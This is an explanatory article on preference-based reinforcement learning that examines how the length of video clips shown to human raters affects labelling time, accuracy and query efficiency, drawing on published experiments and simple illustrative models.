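# How Clip Length Affects Rater Accuracy and Query Efficiency in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

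## Clips, queries and the reward model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by trial and error. At every time step the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and a reward function returns a number for the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the sum of those numbers. Somebody has to write the reward function first, which is easy for a video game because the game already keeps score, but it is unclear what to write for a robot that should scramble an egg.

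Preference-based reinforcement learning learns the reward function from people's judgements. A person, the rater, watches two short videos of the agent and picks the one in which it does better. A neural network called the reward model learns from a few hundred or a few thousand of these choices to predict a reward for any state and action, and the agent trains on those predictions. The rater only has to recognise good behaviour, which people can often do even if they can't perform the task or define success at it.

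Longer clips give raters more context but take more time to watch, and each query still yields only one answer. Whether the extra context is worth the extra time depends partly on the raters and partly on the reward model's calculations. These two factors are easy to confuse because most experiments that vary clip length use no human raters.

A segment is a run of consecutive states and actions from the agent's trajectory, and a clip is the video of a segment shown to the rater. Clip length, *L*, is the number of time steps in the segment (papers also write *H* or *k*). A query is one pair of clips shown to a rater, and a label is the rater's answer.

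### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and on simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. Their system runs three processes side by side, none of which waits for the others:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
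2. The system takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a rater as clips.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the labels gathered so far, and the new version goes back to the first process.

The rater presses one of the four arrow keys to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The two clips generally start from different states because the system cannot reset the environment to an arbitrary state and record two attempts from there.

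To choose which pairs to show the rater, the system keeps an ensemble of three reward models, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and selects those on which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

Raters have to keep labelling clips throughout training, because the agent's behaviour changes and the reward model has to assign rewards to situations that no early clip contained. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. The normal schedule therefore spreads queries across training, with more of them early on. In the runs with human raters, the MuJoCo tasks used 700 queries each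 and the Atari games 5,500, so raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

Later algorithms keep this loop but change parts of it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for comparing such algorithms, describes one called PEBBLE, which much of the later work uses as a baseline. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, so that the earliest clips show more than random movement. It also reuses old experience, relabeling all of it with new reward predictions whenever the reward model changes.

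### How an answer becomes a reward

The reward model outputs a number for each step, but the rater gives one answer about a whole pair of clips. Something has to connect the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons (chess ratings work on a similar principle). Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward at step *t*. The predicted probability that the rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

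$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_{t=1}^{L} \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_{t=1}^{L} \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_{t=1}^{L} \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The sum of rewards over a segment is its partial return, and every step in the clip counts equally towards it. The probability that the rater prefers segment 1 depends only on the difference between the two segments' partial returns. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as segment 1's partial return increasingly exceeds segment 2's.

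Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the rater actually gave:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{labels}} \Big( \mu(1) \log P + \mu(2) \log (1 - P) \Big)$$

Here *P* is the predicted probability that the rater prefers segment 1, so 1 − *P* is the probability for segment 2. The pair μ encodes the label. A preference for segment 1 is (1, 0), a preference for segment 2 is (0, 1), and an indifferent label, which rates the clips as equally good, is (0.5, 0.5). If the rater cannot compare the clips, the system throws the pair away and the loss never includes it. (Not every set-up offers all of these. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, define only the two one-sided labels.)

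A small case makes this concrete. Take two segments of three steps, A and B. Suppose the current reward model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the steps of A, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 for those of B. The partial returns are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. What happens next depends on the answer:

| Rater's answer | μ | Loss | Pressure on each predicted reward in A |
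|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) | 0.31 | up, 0.27 |
| B is better | (0, 1) | 1.31 | down, 0.73 |
| Equally good | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 | down, 0.23 |
| Cannot compare | pair discarded | none | none |

The last column is the slope of the loss with respect to the reward of a single step in A. The slope for a step in B has the same size and the opposite sign. An indifferent label is therefore informative, because training on it pulls the two reward sums together. If the pair is discarded, the model learns nothing from it, even though the rater has spent time on it.

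The label also pushes equally on the predicted rewards for all three steps of A. If the rater preferred A because of something that happened at the third step, the label doesn't record that, and the first two steps get the same credit. Separating the steps takes other queries, in which similar states appear alongside different ones. In a 50-step clip, one label is spread over 50 predictions.

Applying Bradley-Terry to summed rewards also implies that steady differences between behaviours get easier to see as clips get longer. Suppose one behaviour is better than another by a steady 0.1 per step. Over three steps the difference is 0.3, and the predicted probability that the rater picks the better clip is 57%. Over 50 steps the difference is 5 and the probability is 99%. The formula has no term for a rater who loses track halfway through a clip. Christiano and colleagues added a crude allowance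 for error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, regardless of the query or clip length. This keeps the predicted probability below 95% however large the difference.

The loss would also work with other models of how people choose between clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares partial return, still the common default, with regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of optimal ones. The two can favour opposite clips.

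### The oracle

Most published results in this field come from runs in which nobody watched anything. Researchers take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and let a program answer the queries from it. Such a program is a simulated teacher. The simplest kind is the oracle, which adds up the true rewards in each segment and always prefers the higher partial return. (Other simulated teachers make deliberate mistakes.)

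Versions of the oracle differ slightly on ties. In Atari games with sparse rewards, two clips often both contain zero reward, and the oracle of Christiano and colleagues then returned an indifferent label. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the first segment wins only if its total reward is strictly higher, so an exact tie goes to the second. Exact ties should be very rare in their tasks, where dense rewards change a little at every step, but they would still occur with sparse rewards and short clips.

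The main reason to use an oracle is that it saves human time. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds on the average query. Lee and colleagues give their agents up to 20,000 queries on robot-arm tasks and report results over ten runs. At 4 seconds a query, ten runs of 20,000 queries would take about 220 hours of human labelling for one algorithm on one task with one kind of teacher. The oracle answers immediately. Because the true reward function is known, the experimenters can also score the finished agent against it, which they could not do if the goal existed only in a rater's head.

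The oracle can also be used to measure rater accuracy, which from here on means the share of a rater's labels that match the oracle's. This measure only makes sense if raters were asked to judge by the known reward, and the 2017 experiments show how their instructions and that reward can differ. The standard MuJoCo rewards include a penalty for large torques, which Christiano and colleagues removed because a person watching a video can't see torque. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, they told raters to prioritize standing upright, and the agent trained on human labels clearly outperformed the one trained on the oracle's. Counting every disagreement with the oracle on that task as a rater error would be odd.

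Elsewhere, human labels were usually somewhat worse than the oracle's. On the MuJoCo tasks, each human label was between half as efficient as an oracle label and equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as a set of oracle labels 40% smaller. Each human result comes from a single run, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

### Three ways of counting feedback

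Query efficiency is the performance an agent reaches for a given amount of feedback, so the meaning of "half as efficient" depends on how we measure that amount. There are at least three possible measures: labels, steps viewed (each query shows two clips, so 2*L* steps), and minutes of the rater's time.

These can disagree about which clip length is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reaches some target after 1,000 labels on 25-step clips or after 600 labels on 50-step clips, and that a query takes 4 seconds with the short clips and 5 with the long ones. Then, short against long:

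Collecting 1,000 labels on pairs of 25-step clips takes about 67 minutes at 4 seconds per label, and the clips contain 1,000 × 2 × 25 = 50,000 steps in total. Collecting 600 labels on pairs of 50-step clips takes 50 minutes at 5 seconds per label, and the clips contain 600 × 2 × 50 = 60,000 steps.

The long clips require fewer labels and less rating time than the short clips, but the rater has to view more steps. If each long query had taken 7 seconds, the long clips would have required 70 minutes, more than the short clips. The rater's speed alone would have reversed the comparison on time, with the same agent and reward model.

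In earlier work, Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used clips of a second or two instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. In their own experiments, they found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

Rater time matters most to anyone paying raters. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run. An oracle spends no time watching clips, so experiments that use one can report labels or steps but not rater time. Lee and colleagues set their budgets in queries, which is the same as counting labels unless the teacher skips some. When an oracle experiment finds long clips better "for the same budget",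 it has usually used more total footage for the long clips, which the budget doesn't count.

### Clip lengths in use

Papers usually give clip length in steps, and how long a step lasts on screen depends on the simulator and on how the researchers render the video. The table compares some published settings. DeepMind Control is a suite of simulated walking and running tasks, and Meta-world is a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or a window. The last two rows come from Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), whose method, *STAIR*, tries to pair clips from the same stage of a task.

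| Work | Tasks | Steps | Seconds | Steps per second | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari | 25 | 1.7 | 15 | People and an oracle |
| Christiano and colleagues | MuJoCo | 15 to 60, by task | 1.5 | 10 to 40 | People and an oracle |
| Lee and colleagues | DeepMind Control | 50 | none stated | – | Simulated teachers |
| Lee and colleagues | Meta-world | 25 | none stated | – | Simulated teachers |
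| Mu and colleagues | DeepMind Control | 50 | 1.5 | 33 | The researchers |
| Luan and colleagues, which clip is better | Meta-world | 20 | about 1 | about 20 | The researchers |
| Luan and colleagues, same stage or not | Meta-world | 50 | about 2 | about 25 | The researchers |

The clips that people watched all lasted between about 1 and 2 seconds but ranged from 15 to 60 steps. A 50-step segment would last 5 seconds on the slowest of the 2017 MuJoCo tasks and 1.25 seconds on the fastest, so step count alone is a poor guide to how long a clip a rater would watch. Even the two experiments in STAIR appear to use different numbers of steps per second, though both durations are rounded, which may explain the difference.

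Segment length can differ even within the same benchmark. On Meta-world tasks, Lee and colleagues train with 25-step segments, while Luan and colleagues list 50 steps for PEBBLE. In some tasks, a step has no natural duration. In the driving game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a step is one move of a vehicle across a map, and a designer could animate it at any speed.

How much a clip shows depends on how long the task takes, as well as on the clip's length in seconds. In the Meta-world tasks that Luan and colleagues used for their preference experiment, a trained agent finishes within 100 steps. A 20-step clip therefore covers at least a fifth of the task, and a 50-step clip covers at least half, enough to include both the reach for a window handle and part of the pull.

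## How rater time grows with clip length

Raters usually watch clips of 1 to 2 seconds because Christiano and colleagues settled on that length in 2017, based on how much rater time it took. They explain the choice in a few sentences near the end of their paper, citing an experiment without any raters and an informal observation about people. Clips of this length are still in use. The human labels for *CLARIFY* (2025), a method for dealing with ambiguous queries, came from 1.5-second clips.

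### The 2017 labelling sessions

Most raters were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. On two MuJoCo tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, a researcher did the labelling because time was short. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

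These ranges agree only roughly. At 3 to 5 seconds a label, 700 MuJoCo labels take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 Atari labels take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. If no game took more than 5 hours, the Atari raters must have averaged at most about 3.3 seconds a label. The researchers worked at a similar pace when they taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips themselves, answering 900 queries in less than an hour, or under 4 seconds each.

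If both clips play at once, watching the pair once takes about 1.5 seconds, so raters spend at least half of a 3- to 5-second answer on something else, such as working out what is on the screen, watching again, or deciding. Shorter clips can reduce viewing time, but it isn't clear that they reduce the time spent on the rest.

The instructions also affect how much of a clip the rater needs to watch. On Cheetah, the robot should run to the right as fast as possible, and part of a clip may be enough to see which robot is faster. On Reacher, a robot arm should keep its tip close to a target, and the contractors' guide ranked an arm that was near for part of the clip and far for another part below one that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout. A rater who follows that rule has to watch to the end. Rater time could therefore grow differently with clip length on the two tasks, but the published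 3 to 5 seconds is an average over all tasks.

### Single frames and whole clips

To test whether clips were worth using, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight MuJoCo tasks with the full system and with clips cut to one step, a variant they called "no segments". They averaged five runs for each condition, and an oracle supplied 700 labels per run.

They report "large performance differences" and conclude that they would have needed significantly more comparisons with single frames to reach the same results, but they don't say how many more. Their evidence is a set of learning curves, one panel per task, and they don't discuss the tasks separately in the accompanying text.

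The two conditions had the same number of labels but very different amounts of footage. A set of 700 queries covers 1,400 steps with single frames and between 21,000 and 84,000 with clips of 15 to 60 steps. Each single-frame label applied to exactly one step in each segment, so training the reward model didn't require inferring which step was responsible for the label. That advantage evidently didn't make up for the much smaller amount of footage.

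Single frames would probably work less well for a human rater than this experiment suggests. The MuJoCo rewards depend partly on velocity, and the oracle could read the reward at any step directly. A person looking at a still picture of Cheetah can't tell how fast it is running, or even whether it is moving forwards.

Christiano and colleagues didn't run the comparison on Atari, because the reward model there takes four consecutive frames as input. Even a segment of length 1 would have shown a short stretch of motion instead of a single frame. Scoring in Atari is also sparse, so the oracle would have returned far more ties on single frames. Christiano and colleagues note that using clips instead of individual states kept ties from making up a large majority of their data.

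### A fixed cost, then roughly linear growth

The researchers observed rater time only informally. With short clips, raters took a while just to understand the situation. With longer ones, evaluation time was "a roughly linear function of the clip length". Comparing short clips of a second or so was nearly as fast as comparing individual states. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip length for which evaluation time was already in the linear range.

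This rule follows from their other informal finding, that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. While clips are so short that rating time doesn't depend on length, lengthening them makes each label more useful without taking more of the rater's time. Once rating time grows in proportion to length, doubling a clip's length doubles the time but makes the label less than twice as useful. Raters' time should therefore be most productive at the length where this proportional growth begins.

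These observations are hard to check because Christiano and colleagues published no timing curve, no list of the clip lengths they tried, and no figures for human accuracy at different lengths. Readers can't tell whether the linear range began at 1 second or 2, or whether it began at the same length for Pong and a four-legged robot.

### Value per minute in a simple model

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the rule depends on its assumptions. Write *D* for a clip's duration in seconds, since *L* counts steps. Suppose an answer takes 3 seconds for any clip up to 1.5 seconds long, and 2*D* seconds for longer clips:

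$$T(D) = \begin{cases} 3 & D \le 1.5 \\ 2D & D > 1.5 \end{cases}$$

Suppose also that the value of a label, *V*(*D*), grows as the square root of *D*, so that a clip four times as long yields a label worth twice as much. For clips up to 1.5 seconds long, the value per second of rater time is √*D*/3, which rises with *D*. For longer clips it is √*D*/(2*D*) = 1/(2√*D*), which falls. The peak is therefore at 1.5 seconds, where the time curve bends.

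The square root isn't special. Any value function gives the same answer if it starts at zero, never decreases and is concave, meaning that each extra second adds no more than the one before. Below the kink the time is constant, so value per second rises with value, or at least doesn't fall. Above the kink, take two durations *D*₁ < *D*₂. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, including the line from the origin to the point at *D*₂. Therefore

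$$V(D_1) \ge \frac{D_1}{D_2} V(D_2), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{V(D_1)}{2D_1} \ge \frac{V(D_2)}{2D_2}$$

and lengthening the clip beyond the kink never increases value per second. (If value is exactly proportional to duration, every length beyond the kink does equally well.)

Results from simulated labels give this shape some support. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), preferences over longer segments seemed to cover more transitions but give information that was harder to use. This is consistent with value growing more slowly than length, though it doesn't establish concavity.

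Suppose instead that a clip has no value until it has shown 2 seconds of context, and a value of √(*D* − 2) after that. The value curve still starts at zero, but it is no longer concave because it stays flat before it rises. A 1.5-second clip now yields no value per minute, and the best duration is 4 seconds. In general, if the first *c* seconds have no value, the best duration is 2*c* whenever that lies beyond the kink. With these numbers, the original rule still holds if *c* is at most 0.75 seconds.

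The best duration also depends on the time curve. Rater time that is "roughly linear" in clip length may not be proportional to it, because part of the fixed cost could remain on long clips. If short clips still take 3 seconds but clips beyond the kink take 2 + (2/3)*D* seconds (also 3 at the kink), the best duration with the original square-root value moves to 3 seconds. The table gives value per minute, in arbitrary units, for all three cases.

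| Clip duration (seconds) | Original model | Part of the fixed cost remains | First 2 seconds worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | **24.5** | 24.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 25.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 17.3 | **26.0** | 10.0 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 25.7 | **10.6** |
| 6 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 10.0 |

In the middle column, a 6-second clip does exactly as well as a 1.5-second one, and no length in between does more than about 6% better, so a laboratory in that situation could use almost any length in the range. In the last column, a 1.5-second clip does very badly. A wrong guess about context is therefore more serious than one about the fixed time, because it can waste all of the raters' time rather than some of it.

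### Response times since 2017

Later papers report more response times, mostly for clips of about the same length. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the 2017 method to nine games and gave the agent recordings of an expert player as well as preference labels. They kept the 25-step, 1.7-second clips and converted labels into human time at a flat rate of 750 an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. At that rate, their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours.

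Counting in hours let them compare the human effort spent on preferences with the effort spent on demonstrations. They describe preferences as an inefficient way to get information from people, at a few hundred bits per hour. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 750 choices an hour carry at most 750 bits. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. Timed at 15 steps per second, as they count it, the demonstrations for one game took between 12 and 84 minutes to record. Halving the full label schedule saves about four and a half hours.

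A rater's choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, whatever their length. Longer clips are worth the extra viewing time only if they make that bit sufficiently more useful to the reward model.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the speed of 20 raters with no prior knowledge of the tasks. The raters taught Cheetah, Swimmer or Hopper from clips of 1 to 2 seconds. Each had 30 minutes to compare pairs of clips and 30 minutes to rate single clips as good or bad, in random order. They averaged 8.7 comparisons per minute and 14.03 ratings per minute.

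| Work | Clip duration (seconds) | Answer | Seconds per answer | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 1.5 to 1.7 | Choice between two clips | 3 to 5 | Reported average |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 1.7 | Choice between two clips | 3.6 | 5,000 labels in about 5 hours |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 1.7 | Choice between two clips | 4.8 | 750 labels an hour |
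| White and colleagues | 1 to 2 | Choice between two clips | 6.9 | 8.7 answers a minute |
| White and colleagues | 1 to 2 | Rating of one clip | 4.3 | 14.03 answers a minute |

Raters take almost twice as long per choice in the fourth row as in the second, although the clips are roughly the same length. Practice may explain some of this, since the 2017 contractors worked through hundreds or thousands of pairs. A rate averaged over a whole session also includes pauses and any wait for new clips. Response times from different papers are therefore weak evidence about the effect of clip length, because the raters, tasks and software differ at least as much as the clips do.

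The two rates from White and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much time extra footage adds, because a comparison shows two clips and a rating shows one. The second clip added about 2.6 seconds. If footage were the only difference, the remaining 1.7 seconds of a rating would be a fixed time needed for any answer. But the two answers require different judgements, and on Cheetah a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which would be impossible if both included the same fixed time and differed only in footage. White and colleagues attribute that result mainly to pairs that looked very similar, so similarity can apparently slow raters down as much as another clip does.

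The clearest figures for much longer videos come from a different task. Annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026), a method for evaluating generated videos of robots, marked each event in a video, set its boundaries to a tenth of a second and described it. This took about 24 times as long as the footage because they watched each video more than once and reviewed candidate events at reduced speed. A one-minute video took five to six times as long to label as a ten-second one. If labelling time grows linearly with video length, the fixed time per video is at most the time needed to label 2.5 seconds of footage. Videos longer than 40 seconds made up 14% of the total but took nearly half of all labelling time.

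This supports nearly proportional growth when people have to inspect everything. A rater who only needs to pick the better clip can stop watching once the answer is clear, so rating time may not grow at the same rate.

The slope also depends on the question. *Beyond Labels* (2026) chose queries for the information they would yield per second of expected response time, much as in the model above, and fitted the response times to data from people. It varied the number of items in a query, not clip length. Each extra item added much more time when people had to rank and label the whole set than when they only had to find the most positive word. Queries about a robot's signals in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) took 27 seconds on average, several times longer than any comparison in the table.

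Nobody appears to have published response times for pairwise choices at several clip lengths with the same raters and tasks. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experienced users give feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each of two interfaces, so both interfaces got the same 21 minutes of human time. Comparing two or three clip lengths in the same way would test the 2017 rule directly, if the researchers also trained an agent on each set of labels.

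### When a short clip shows too little

The Atari game Qbert may be a real example of the model's last column. In the 2017 experiments, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate". They also say that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

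The oracle labelled clips of the same length, and its agent learned more slowly than one trained on the game's own score but eventually came close to matching it. So 25-step clips were enough for a program that could read the score. Rater confusion is therefore a plausible explanation, but there are others. Human labels did somewhat worse than the oracle's on most of the games, and the researchers suggest that contractors may have disagreed with one another or labelled at uneven rates. Nobody repeated the one human run on Qbert with longer clips.

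Ibarz and colleagues then used human labels on Qbert, also with 1.7-second clips, and it wasn't among the three games on which human labels did clearly worse than the oracle's. This shows that clips of that length needn't prevent learning on Qbert, but it isn't evidence that the raters found them any clearer, because the agent also had demonstrations, which helped greatly on that game.

They also compared what the reward models had learned. Over 25 steps, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the model trained on oracle labels captured them. Over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute of play, both models agreed well with the true score. Apparently, the raters' labels on short clips still reflected enough of the large differences for the model to learn them, even though the small differences were lost.

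In 2017, contractors were instructed to play each game for five minutes before labelling it, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. This way, they learn some of what they need before the first query. Spread over 1,000 queries, the five minutes adds only 0.3 seconds to each.

The instructions also told raters to judge only what they saw. If the agent fires at an enemy ship and the clip ends before the shot lands, the rater shouldn't count a hit. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, the rater should treat its play as average. These rules make answers more consistent, but neither they nor playing the game beforehand can show raters an outcome that falls outside the clip. That requires a longer clip or one cut at a better moment.

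In the human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated single clips of Reacher and Hopper. The researchers used 50 steps for Reacher, which is a whole episode, but found 50 steps of Hopper "too short to adequately assess behavior". They allowed up to 200 steps for Hopper, but no more, because much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. They did not consider response time in setting either limit.

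The Hopper clips also differed in length, because some ended early when the robot failed. Longer clips therefore tended to show better behaviour, and a participant could have guessed a rating partly from when the video stopped. Unequal lengths would also cause a problem in a pairwise query, because the standard reward model compares *sums* of rewards, and a longer clip has more terms in its sum.

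Some tasks have natural points at which to cut a clip. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), people judged episodes in which one participant gave an instruction and another carried it out. Judging whole episodes was slower and harder because long sequences required more concentration and more dexterity with the controls. The researchers removed the part before the instruction and set a time limit based on human play, in which over 95% of episodes ended within 60 seconds of the instruction. This saves rater time without cutting off many outcomes, but it requires a task with a recognisable start and end, unlike Cheetah, in which the agent runs continuously.

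In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) say that clip length is challenging to choose and suggest letting the rater choose it or adapting it during training. A rater who could extend unclear pairs by a second or two would spend extra time only on those pairs. Both clips in a pair would have to grow by the same number of steps to keep their summed rewards comparable.

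## When raters err or cannot tell two clips apart

An extra second or two of video helps a rater only if the pair was unclear because the clips showed too little. Two clips can also be hard to compare because the agent does about equally well in both, or because each clip is better in a different way. More footage may not help much when the clips are nearly tied, and it could make it harder to weigh good moments against bad ones.

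Four studies tested how human raters handle hard pairs: Mu and colleagues, Luan and colleagues, *CLARIFY*, and Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues' *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). None asked raters the same question about clips of different lengths. They show which pairs people get wrong when clips are short, so conclusions about longer clips have to be inferred.

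### Why some pairs are hard

If one simulated robot walks slightly faster than another and earns 0.1 more reward per step, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that longer clips make the difference easier to see. How much easier depends on how raters judge. A rater might add up small advantages as they occur, with some error each time. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the total error grows as √*L* while the advantage grows as *L*, the clip length. Or the rater might form a single impression of each robot's speed, which may hardly improve after the first moments.

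The table uses invented numbers for both possibilities. For the rater who adds up reward, the error in the perceived difference has a standard deviation of 1 at each step. For the rater who judges average speed, the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 reward per step, regardless of clip length. With these values, the two raters are equally accurate on 25-step clips.

| Steps in the clip | Bradley-Terry prediction | Rater who adds up | Rater who judges average speed |
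|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 69% | 69% |
| 50 | 99% | 76% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 69% |

Longer clips help a rater who compares totals, but not one who compares average speed. Both raters are much less accurate than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so a simple mistake on a long clip can change the predicted rewards a lot.

Pairs are also hard when events point in opposite directions. One robot strides well and then stumbles, while the other shuffles along without falling. Longer clips should make such conflicts more common because they have room for more events. Suppose that an impressive stride and a stumble each occur with probability 0.2 in any given second, independently of each other. The chance that a clip contains both is then 4% for a 1-second clip, 13% for 2 seconds and 45% for 5 seconds. (These rates are invented too.)

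Researchers often settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the criteria. When Mu and colleagues had people judge the two-legged Walker robot on its running task, the instructions said to check first whether each robot was upright, and to compare speeds only if both were or neither was. The oracle adds up rewards without ranking the criteria, so a robot that runs fast and falls near the end of the clip may outscore one that stays upright and barely moves. A rater who followed the instructions would then count as wrong.

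The suspected problem with short Qbert clips is that they give raters too little context. Longer clips should ease this problem more reliably than any other, provided that the extra steps include the missing outcome.

### Accuracy on close pairs

Mu and colleagues acted as raters themselves to test the effect of small differences in return. They picked the better clip from pairs of 50-step clips from four DeepMind Control tasks, answering 60 queries at each of three differences in return (500, 100 and 10). Their answers matched the oracle's less often as the difference shrank. They report the match rates only in a bar chart, so the size of the effect is hard to cite. Sixty answers per level would also give only a rough estimate of it, since the 95% margin of error for a rater who is right 75% of the time is about ±11 percentage points.

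The differences of 500 and 100 probably refer to the whole 1,000-step episodes that the clips came from, because the reward in DeepMind Control tasks is at most 1 per step, so the partial returns of two 50-step clips can differ by at most 50. If so, the raters had to judge which of two episodes was better from a short extract of each, and some of their errors arose because the extract came from the best part of the weaker episode. Longer clips should reduce such errors because they show more of each episode.

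*CLARIFY* reports a similar test, also rated by its own researchers, that used clips of the same length but let raters skip unclear pairs. Each of the three runs had 20 queries per level of difference between the clips. On Walker's walking task the levels were 30, 10 and 1, all of which are possible for 50-step clips. When the difference was larger, raters answered a larger share of the pairs and were more accurate.

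Raters skip close pairs more often than other pairs, but they also make more errors on the ones they do answer, so the option to skip doesn't remove all the errors. Errors seem to cluster where the clips are close, which is a problem for the reward model of Christiano and colleagues because it assumed that 10% of answers are random whatever the query.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start from the same difficulty with subtle differences in *Comparing Comparisons*. They propose a new type of query about how distinguishable clips are, partly because an ordinary choice shows which clip is better but not by how much.

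### How query selection makes pairs harder

Raters seldom see random pairs. Many systems choose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, and Mu and colleagues give an approximate proof that these tend to be close ones. They assume that each model estimates a segment's return with a random error, of standard deviation *c*, around the true value. Write Δ for the true difference in return between the two segments. Each model turns its estimated difference into a probability that the rater prefers segment 1, and the variance of that probability across the ensemble is approximately

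$$\text{Var} \approx \mu(1-\mu)\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

For a given *c*, only μ varies from pair to pair. The product μ(1 − μ) is largest when μ is one half, which happens when Δ is zero. If *c* is 2, the variance is 0.127 for a tie, 0.101 for a difference of 2, 0.037 for a difference of 5 and 0.004 for a difference of 10. The variance is small when the true difference is large because all the models put the probability near 1, even if their estimates of the difference vary.

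The proof requires errors that are centred on zero and have the same spread for every pair. A reward model early in training probably meets neither condition, so the result is more convincing later in training.

This kind of selection could cancel part of the benefit of longer clips. Longer clips should make near-ties rarer among random pairs, at least when the behaviours differ steadily. But Christiano and colleagues keep only one candidate pair in ten. If near-ties fall from 20% of the candidates to 10%, there are still enough of them to fill every query the rater sees. One could easily check whether this happens in practice by using an oracle to count near-ties among the selected pairs at several clip lengths.

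The results with human raters in *CLARIFY* suggest how much the selection of pairs can matter. *CLARIFY* learns from the pairs that raters skipped and filters out similar pairs. The paper compares it on Walker's walking task with OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement alone. Both methods learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and raters gave 100 pieces of feedback in each of three runs per method.

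| | *CLARIFY* | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that raters answered | 63% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 67% |
| Right answers per 100 pairs | about 55 | about 36 |
| Wrong answers per 100 pairs | about 8 | about 18 |
| Finished agent's return | 421 | 266 |

The two middle rows are products of the averages above them, assuming that accuracy refers only to answered pairs. Raters skipped nearly half of OPRL's pairs and disagreed with the oracle on about a third of the rest, even though they could have skipped those too. That is a high rate of disagreement for raters who wrote the instructions themselves. Some of it may come from overconfidence, and some from the ranking of criteria, which on this task put stability first, speed second and posture third, while the oracle added up rewards. A longer clip might reveal a difference that the rater overlooked, but it wouldn't make the ranking agree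 with the oracle's sum.

The gap in returns is suggestive, but its size is uncertain with three runs per method. In a separate experiment, a simulated teacher computed the labels and skipped close pairs. With a budget of 200 queries, *CLARIFY* reached a return of about 796 and OPRL about 646. The human runs used half as many queries, so their lower returns don't by themselves show that human labels are worse.

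### Clips from different stages of a task

Luan and colleagues studied pairs that are awkward for another reason. In a robot-arm task with several stages, the two clips in a random pair often come from different stages. They took 20-step clips from agents that had already learned the Meta-world tasks, using only clips that began within the first 100 steps. They then labelled 20 pairs per task themselves, choosing the first clip, the second clip or "indistinguishable".

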